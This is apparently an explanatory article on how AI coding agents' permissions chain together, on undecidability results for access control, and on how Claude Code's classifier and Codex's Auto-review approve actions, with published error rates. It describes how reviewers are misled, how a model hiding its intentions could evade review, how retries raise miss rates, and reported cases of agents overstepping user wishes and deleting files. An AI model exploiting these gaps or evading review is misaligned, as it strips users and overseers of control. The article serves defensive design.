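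## How one permission leads to others

Permission to run the colour-theme command leads to no other permissions, but permission to operate an app can, because most apps can open files, start programs or pass data to other apps. Anyone who writes an exception for such an app needs to know what the agent could reach in two or three steps, and a short calculation can help to work that out.

### The calculation

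Let P₀ be the set of permissions the agent holds once the exception is in force. Let A(P) be the actions that a set of permissions P enables, and Y(A) the further permissions that those actions yield. Then repeat

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∪ Y(A(Pₖ))

until a round adds nothing new, and call the final set P*. The exception is safe for a protected permission, such as permission to change the host's settings, only if that permission is not in P*.

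The calculation always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one permission from a finite list. With 200 permissions and 1,000 links between them, a computer would need at most 200 rounds of 1,000 checks, which takes well under a second.

Take a hypothetical host that gives an agent full control of any app the user approves, but never of the host's own window. The machine has a calculator, an email app, a browser, a code editor with a terminal panel, and the host. The agent may already use the calculator and the email app. The user is now thinking of approving the editor, so that the agent can use its debugger on the failing test. Five links connect these permissions:

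| An agent that can | can also | because |
|---|---|---|
| operate the email app | open web pages | messages contain links |
| operate the editor | run commands as the user | the editor has a terminal panel |
| operate the editor | write any of the user's files | the editor can save wherever the user can |
| run commands as the user | write any of the user's files | the commands have the user's rights |
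| write any of the user's files | change the host's settings | the host keeps its settings in one of those files |

Without the editor, the agent gains the ability to open web pages in round 1 and nothing in round 2, so the host's settings stay out of reach. The next table adds the editor, first with all five links and then with one link removed:

| | All five links | No terminal panel | Settings file closed to the user's account |
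|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Calculator, email, editor | Calculator, email, editor | Calculator, email, editor |
| Round 1 adds | Web pages, commands, files | Web pages, files | Web pages, commands, files |
| Round 2 adds | Host's settings | Host's settings | Nothing |
| Is the editor safe to approve? | No | No | Yes, for the host's settings |

Denying the user's account write access to the settings file blocks the last step before the protected permission. This stops every route that ends with writing the file as that user, including routes nobody listed. Removing the terminal panel would not work, because the agent could still open the file in the editor and save it.

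### What the calculation can miss

Passing the test for one protected permission doesn't mean passing it for another. In the last column, the agent still gains the ability to run commands as the user without the host checking them. Removing the terminal panel as well wouldn't solve this, because an agent that can write any of the user's files can put a command in a shell startup file for the shell to run later. The table of links omits this link, and adding it puts commands back in the result. It would be simpler not to approve the editor, and to let the agent work through file tools that the host confines to the project.

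It is better to include a doubtful link between permissions, because omitting a real one can make a dangerous exception look safe, whereas including one that doesn't work in practice only causes a false alarm.

Some actions also need two permissions. For example, an agent can send private files out only if it has both permission to read them and network access. Two exceptions that each pass the test alone can therefore fail it together, so P₀ has to include every exception in force.

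Claude Code's approval prompts show users only the first step in how one permission can lead to others. In May 2026, for example, the prompt for Finder carried Anthropic's warning "Can read or write any file". The user still has to work out that those files include the host application's settings.

### When no algorithm can give the answer

The calculation relies on a fixed list of permissions and links. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems whose users and programs can create new programs and files. Like Anderson, they describe a system as a table of rights, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right from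 a cell, creating a subject, creating an object, destroying a subject and destroying an object.

In one example from Harrison and colleagues, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to read one of them. The right has then "leaked", because a command has added it to a cell of the table that lacked it. They point out that leaks aren't necessarily bad, since any interesting system lets people hand out rights. To find the harmful leaks, they suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before running the test. Otherwise the test always returns "unsafe", because an owner can always give a right away. For an agent's host, this means leaving out the user, who is allowed to change any setting, and asking what rights the agent could obtain alone.

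Their main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting table, whether a right can leak. The proof uses access rights to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols:

1. Each used cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is at that cell, they also record the machine's current state.
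3. Each possible move becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others. If the machine reaches a new part of the tape, the command creates a new subject.
4. One right represents the machine's final state, so this right leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for an arbitrary system. For at least one system, no algorithm can even decide safety for every starting table.

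Restricting the commands changes the answer:

| Commands in the system | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any | No |
| None that create subjects or objects | Yes, but it probably needs exponential time |
| One basic operation each | Yes, but no fast method is known for all such systems |

Harrison and colleagues call the one-operation systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. They also note that the limits of a real machine make the question decidable in principle, but not easy.

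The result does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem with checking the grammars of programming languages. No single algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is unambiguous, but people can write a particular grammar and prove that it is. They advise anyone who wants to verify an operating system to work on restricted or individual cases.

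Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns its main result. One error was assuming that a test of one-operation systems can ignore deletions. Suppose an agent already has a right, and one command deletes it before another restores it. By the 1976 definition the right has leaked, although the agent has only regained a right it started with. Tripunitara and Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. They show that this question is also undecidable in general, even for one named subject, object and right. For a host, the question would be whether a particular agent can gain permission to change particular settings.

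### Keeping exceptions easy to check

The permission calculation addresses Tripunitara and Li's version of the question, but for a much simpler system in which the agent creates nothing. The calculation ignores any permissions the agent loses. This is cautious because each link only requires that certain permissions be present, so losing one never opens a new route.

Real agents create subagents, sessions, extensions and scheduled tasks, each of which may have its own permissions. A host can account for this by treating all of them as one agent that holds all their permissions. If the combined agent cannot reach the host's settings, no single session can. Harrison and colleagues use a similar step in their proof for one-operation systems, replacing newly created objects with an existing subject. This approach produces more false alarms, because one session running without approvals would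 make the combined agent fail the test even if no other session could influence it.

An exception is easiest to check if:

- it names an object that already exists, and doesn't let the agent create anything that has permissions of its own;
- it doesn't let the agent pass a permission on;
- it accepts values from a fixed list, not commands or code;
- it depends on permissions the agent has, and not on ones it lacks.

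The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a rule allows network access unless the session has read private files. If the host loses its record that the session read them, network access returns, so the calculation can no longer ignore what gets lost. It would have to assume that network access is always available.

The colour-theme command meets all four conditions, but many rules in current products don't, usually because their wording covers more than intended.

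### An app that opens another app

In Anthropic's example, a link in an email opens Chrome without the user's approval. The example is easier to analyse if opening a page, seeing the browser and clicking in it are treated as three separate permissions. An agent that can only open pages cannot read them or click anything on them. But the browser still requests the page, often from a site where the user is signed in, and the web address may carry data to that site.

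The best remedy is to avoid operating the email app. Cowork tries a connector first, and an email connector can supply the text of a message without Claude clicking anything in the app. If the task needs the app itself, the user can choose a default browser that isn't signed in to any accounts. The page will still open, but there will be no account to act on.

### Rules that match the text of a command

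A rule about a shell command usually matches the command's text. As Anthropic described it in October 2026, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts, removes certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit, and compares each part with the rules. A deny rule applies if any part matches. Claude Code runs the whole command without a prompt only if it has a reason to allow every part.

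A command whose text doesn't match the rule can often start the same program. Anthropic therefore says that a deny or ask rule of this kind isn't a security boundary around the program. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for commands as "guardrails against accidents".

If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, the user may see an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule fails to match a harmful one, the agent may run it. Claude Code accounts for this difference in some cases, such as when a command begins by setting an environment variable. A deny rule still matches such a command, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones.

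In the permission calculation, a deny rule that matches a command's text should not count as removing a link. A sandbox restriction can count, because it doesn't depend on how the agent writes the command. A rule that denies the whole shell tool is also stronger than a text match, because Claude Code then hides the tool from Claude. Claude Code applies the same denial to Cowork's shell tool, which has a different name, but never extends an allow rule to it.

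In the running example, a user might try to limit the package download to one website by writing the site's address into an allow rule for a command-line download tool. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because they miss ordinary variations, such as a short link that redirects to the permitted site. It suggests denying the download tools and having Claude fetch pages through a separate tool with rules for each domain. If the limit must hold, the user should also use the sandbox's list of allowed network destinations.

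### Rules that allow any program

Some allow rules are so broad that they let the agent run arbitrary code. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program. In the calculation, such a rule grants everything the sandbox allows or, if there is no sandbox, everything the user can do.

For this reason, Claude Code suspends the broadest permission rules in auto mode. Anthropic's November 2026 list of these included rules that allow all shell commands, starting other agents, running a language interpreter such as Python with any arguments, package managers' "run" commands, and Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell.

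Rules for Monitor stayed in effect until version 2.1.236. They gave shell access through a tool with a different name, so someone listing the ways to get shell access could easily miss them.

Claude Code restores the suspended rules when the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches to Manual mode for closer supervision could therefore get less, because a restored rule that allows every shell command would suppress most prompts, and the classifier would no longer review the commands. Deleting the rule prevents this. Claude Code offers to remove such rules from the user's settings after the user accepts a draft from the command that sets up auto mode.

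Anthropic warns that the remaining narrower rules can still allow a script path or option that their author didn't foresee. In auto mode, the classifyAllShell setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands. The classifier then reviews nearly all shell commands, and each has to wait for a decision.

A rule may also allow more than it appears to. Some developer tools run whatever command follows their name, so a rule that allows the tool with any arguments allows any command. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each permitted command, naming the tool and the command it runs.

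### Denials and wildcards

The permissions an agent can gain are easier to limit when deny rules always override allow rules. An administrator can assume that users have allowed everything the deny rules don't block, then calculate which permissions the agent could reach. If the protected permission isn't among them, no allow rule added later can put it within reach. If a more specific rule could override a denial, the administrator would have to repeat the calculation for each new exception.

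This guarantee requires denials that work, which rules out deny rules that only match text. On a personal account without managed settings, an installed Claude Code mod can also override a deny rule, so the links must include permission to write mods.

In June 2026, deny rules overrode allow rules in Codex's network settings. OpenAI accepted a wildcard for all destinations only in allow rules, where it covered any public host the user hadn't denied. It told users to treat the wildcard as broad network access. Users can avoid granting such broad access by allowing only the hosts or domains that the task needs.

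OpenAI doesn't explain in detail why a local or private address needs an exact entry instead of a wildcard, but a likely reason is that local services often accept requests from any program that can connect to them. Otherwise, a rule written for the public web could give the agent control of another program. Codex similarly restricts Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate. When its network proxy is on, commands can reach only the sockets the user has listed.

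Codex checks where a permitted hostname leads, but OpenAI says this reduces, rather than eliminates, the risk of the hostname changing its destination. Where that risk is a concern, OpenAI recommends enforcing network restrictions at a lower level of the network.

Because deny rules always override allow rules, some reasonable exceptions are awkward to make. A user may want to stop Claude from reading any file whose name ends in ".env", because these often hold passwords, but let it read a harmless sample. In Claude Code, an allow rule for the sample has no effect. According to Anthropic, the user has to put the exemption in the deny list, after the rule it modifies. The exemption only overrides rules from the same source, so a project's settings cannot cancel an administrator's denial.

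Combining sets of rules can also widen access. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers and sandboxes, combines the allow rules from all the policies that apply to a sandbox. The sandbox can reach any destination that at least one policy allows, unless a rule explicitly denies it. By default, a policy called Open always applies, except in local sandboxes. If Open is as permissive as its name suggests, adding a narrow policy restricts nothing, so the user has to either add explicit denials or make Open optional and leave it out.

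## Who approves an exception, and how reliable the approval is

An exception is only as good as the decision to grant it. The approver can be the user at a prompt, a standing rule, an administrator or a reviewing model. They differ in when the decision happens and what information goes into it:

| Approver | Time of the decision | Information available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at a prompt | Just before the action | The task, and whatever the prompt shows | Approves without reading |
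| Standing rule | Before anyone knows the action | The pattern its author wrote | Covers actions its author didn't foresee |
| Administrator | Before the session, for many users | The organisation's policies, but not the task | One mistake affects everyone |
| Reviewing model | Just before the action | Part of the session's transcript | Misreads what the user agreed to |

### Users at a prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic said the figure had reached 97% by August. Most requests are harmless, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. How often users refuse dangerous requests is a more useful measure.

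Anthropic tested how reliably people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

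An approval from these testers was almost no evidence that a command was acceptable. Even if they had approved every harmless command, an approval would have multiplied the odds that a command was acceptable by only 1/0.864, or about 1.16, compared with 9.5 for the attentive user in the earlier invented example. The testers would also have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

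The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring, but testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

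Earlier research on other software found similar problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings as the warnings were repeated, and in which users did not always understand the permission requests they were shown.

In a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general.

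Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Many approval prompts give users very little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damage to files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains.

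According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people will read and refuse a proposal if it arrives rarely and describes something they care about, although some of the plan rejections are surely disagreements about the approach and have nothing to do with danger.

### Standing rules

A rule avoids the fatigue of approving actions one at a time, but the person who writes it has to decide before seeing the actions it will cover, and may not have thought about it much. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. One such click can approve actions for months. The paper's system limits each "Always Allow" approval to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version it was compared with granted access to the whole tool.

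Among Claude Code's terminal users in June 2026, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that let a language interpreter run almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had written a shell rule, so either nearly all or about half of the people with shell rules had approved arbitrary code.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file contained a permanent approval for a command that starts Codex with no sandbox and no approval requirements.

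### Administrators

An administrator can decide in advance, when no half-finished task is waiting for the answer. In May, OpenAI (2026) described this arrangement for its own use of Codex. Its administrators require a sandbox for Codex, allow the network destinations they expect, and block others outright. Within those limits, users can approve a single action, or a type of action for the session.

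An administrator's decision applies widely, so a mistake can affect many people. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If auto mode was the wrong choice for a few teams with unusual systems, it became their default too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an error rate for administrators' decisions, so the case for relying on administrators rests on their knowledge of policy and their distance from the task.

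### How Claude Code's classifier reviews an action

When permission rules and the built-in exemptions don't settle an action, auto mode sends it to the classifier. Anthropic's accounts from March and November 2026 give these steps:

1. Claude Code collects the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions, and Claude's tool calls apart from read-only lookups. It leaves out Claude's own messages and the results of its tools.
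2. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
3. If the first stage allows the action, Claude Code runs it.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before giving the final verdict.
5. If the second stage also blocks it, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block.

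Suppose the web page about the failing test tells the agent to upload the user's passwords. The page's text may persuade Claude but not the classifier, which never receives it. The classifier sees only the proposed upload, which the user never requested. Claude's messages are also withheld from the classifier, because Claude might otherwise persuade it to make a bad decision by claiming that the user had already agreed.

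Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

If Claude proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier's view is too narrow to show whether Claude found the job's name in a query or made it up. Claude Code therefore supplies some facts itself, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command would discard.

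Anthropic describes these inputs only for the requests that Claude Code itself sends. By November, Anthropic's servers were reviewing actions in many sessions, and those reviews may not leave out the same material.

When auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user can resume it by approving the action in the prompt. Users cannot change these limits.

### What counts as the user's consent

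Anthropic explained in October that a specific request from the user can override the classifier's soft block rules but not its hard ones. To run an action that a hard rule blocks, the user has to leave auto mode or perform the action themselves.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. If Claude then tries to overwrite the branch's history, the classifier may treat the general request as consent. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic said in March that it had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

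*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets a standard for people or models that judge consent after the fact. A user's "go ahead" in a separate turn authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. Questions, silence and earlier approvals for different work do not authorise anything.

Claude Code's classifier can't fully apply that standard, because it isn't shown what Claude proposed before the user said "go ahead". This is probably one reason Anthropic asks users to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Requests to change the host need the same precision, because "Stop asking me about this" could refer to one command, all shell commands, or the whole approval system.

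### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's reviewing model handles only requests that would otherwise stop for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in its version of May 2026, and OpenAI's security documentation of June describe the following sequence:

1. Codex asks to cross a boundary, for example to use the network or to edit a file outside the workspace.
2. The host sends the request to a separate Codex agent with the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. The reviewer can also make read-only checks of its own.
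3. The reviewer grades the risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions.
4. The action does not run if the review fails or times out, but Codex learns that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.
5. After a denial, Codex must choose a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

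Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. When Claude Code reaches its limit, it goes back to prompting the user instead.

A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action. The reviewer receives the override but can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. OpenAI still has the user, not the reviewer, decide whether computer use can operate a new app.

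OpenAI's reviewer reads tool outputs, so it can check where a file name or an instruction came from, but those outputs may also contain hostile text addressed to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say that human and model testers found cases where Auto-review was misled into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

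Both companies keep the reviewer separate from the agent that wants the permission. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) offers some supporting evidence from phone agents that answer permission pop-ups during a task. Telling the agents to check whether the task needed each permission greatly reduced unnecessary grants, but some models then refused permissions the task needed.

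### Published error rates

The companies' figures come from very different tests:

| Reviewer and date | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
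| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

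The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of missed danger, but it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only attacks that run outside code or send data away. The rate was 9.8% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although OpenAI says most of those cases were not serious.

Anthropic's August figures suggest that the classifier has improved, but they do not directly replace the March figures because they come from different test sets. Anthropic has changed its default model since then, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. No newer false-block rate for ordinary work seems to be available, and OpenAI does not appear to have updated its April figures.

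The outside test AmPermBench covered 253 actions under Claude Code's auto mode. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), the test's prompts were deliberately unclear about the target and the risk, so blocking even a safe action could be correct. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated review missed some of the overreaching actions in the test.

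Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with approvals off, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier added. For Codex, the rate was 19.03% in full-access mode, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

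### A thousand reviewed actions

These rates can be turned into numbers of actions. Let *b* be the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its rate of blocking harmless actions. In 1,000 reviewed actions,

harmful actions that pass = 1,000 × *b* × *m*

harmless actions stopped = 1,000 × (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose that 1% of the actions are harmful, so that there are 10 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones:

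| Approver | Rates used | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | *m* = 86.4% | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier, March | *m* = 17%, *f* = 0.4% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Codex's Auto-review, April | *m* = 9.7%, *f* = 0.9% | 1.0 | 8.9 |

OpenAI measured its reviewer's misses on synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the table doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is safer than Claude Code's. Anthropic's 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions may also be based on a total that includes calls its fixed rules approved without the classifier. If so, the classifier blocked more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it reviewed.

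The assumed 1% rate of harmful actions is probably too high for ordinary work. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, and some of those seven may have been harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, Claude Code's classifier would let through 0.17 harmful actions per 1,000 actions and still block four harmless ones. About five in six blocks would then be false alarms. A user who notices this may start approving blocked actions as automatically as they approve prompts.

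Retries raise the effective miss rate. The user is consulted again only after three blocks in a row, so an agent can make three attempts before that happens. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass in about 43% of cases (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier will often judge similar commands alike. Even so, the effect of retries is a good reason to tell the agent not to look for a way around a block.

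False blocks almost never trigger the limit by chance. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, an agent would have to take about 5,000 of them to collect 20 false blocks. Repeated blocks therefore usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, or that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't.

### Changes to keep with a person

Wrongly approving an ordinary command usually causes only the harm that command does, but wrongly approving a change that turns off review also affects every later action. Under the table's assumptions, 10 of the next 1,000 actions would be harmful and run, instead of 1.7, and this rate would continue until someone noticed.

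That difference suggests a division of decisions about the host:

| Change | Suitable approver |
|---|---|
| Switch between built-in colour themes | A standing rule |
| Open one package server for one command | The reviewing model |
| Add a permanent permission rule | The user, on a settings page closed to agents |
| Turn off approvals or the sandbox | The user, before the session starts, if the administrator allows it |
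| Change the reviewer's policy, managed settings or the destination of logs | The administrator |

Current products don't fully follow this division. In auto mode, the classifier can approve Claude's writes to its own settings. In Codex, an edit to config.toml in the user's home folder would be outside the workspace, so with Auto-review on, the request would normally go to the reviewing model. OpenAI lists persistent weakening of security among the things the reviewer should block. The reviewer should therefore stop the agent with the failing test from giving itself permanent network access, but this depends entirely on a model's judgment.

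Asking a person to approve an exception helps only if they consider the request before deciding. If it is one of 50 prompts, they will probably approve it by reflex, like the rest. A host could instead list proposed changes to its settings on one page, with the old and new values side by side, and leave them there until the user chooses to look. This would make them more like plans and diffs, which people seem to read.

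The argument against requiring human approval is that waiting for it wastes much of an agent's value and can make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although they may already have been more productive. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs agents overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt.

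Users who tire of prompts also tend to remove the protections altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, according to Anthropic's August post. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and a model graded the sessions, so the comparison doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference.

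This is a strong argument against asking a person about every command. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a person's approval for changes to the host's own controls, because ordinary tasks rarely need such changes. If even ten of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot had concerned the host's settings, a person would have reviewed those ten and the reviewing model would have handled the other 710. An overnight run would occasionally have to finish without a change the agent had requested, and the user could decide on it in the morning.
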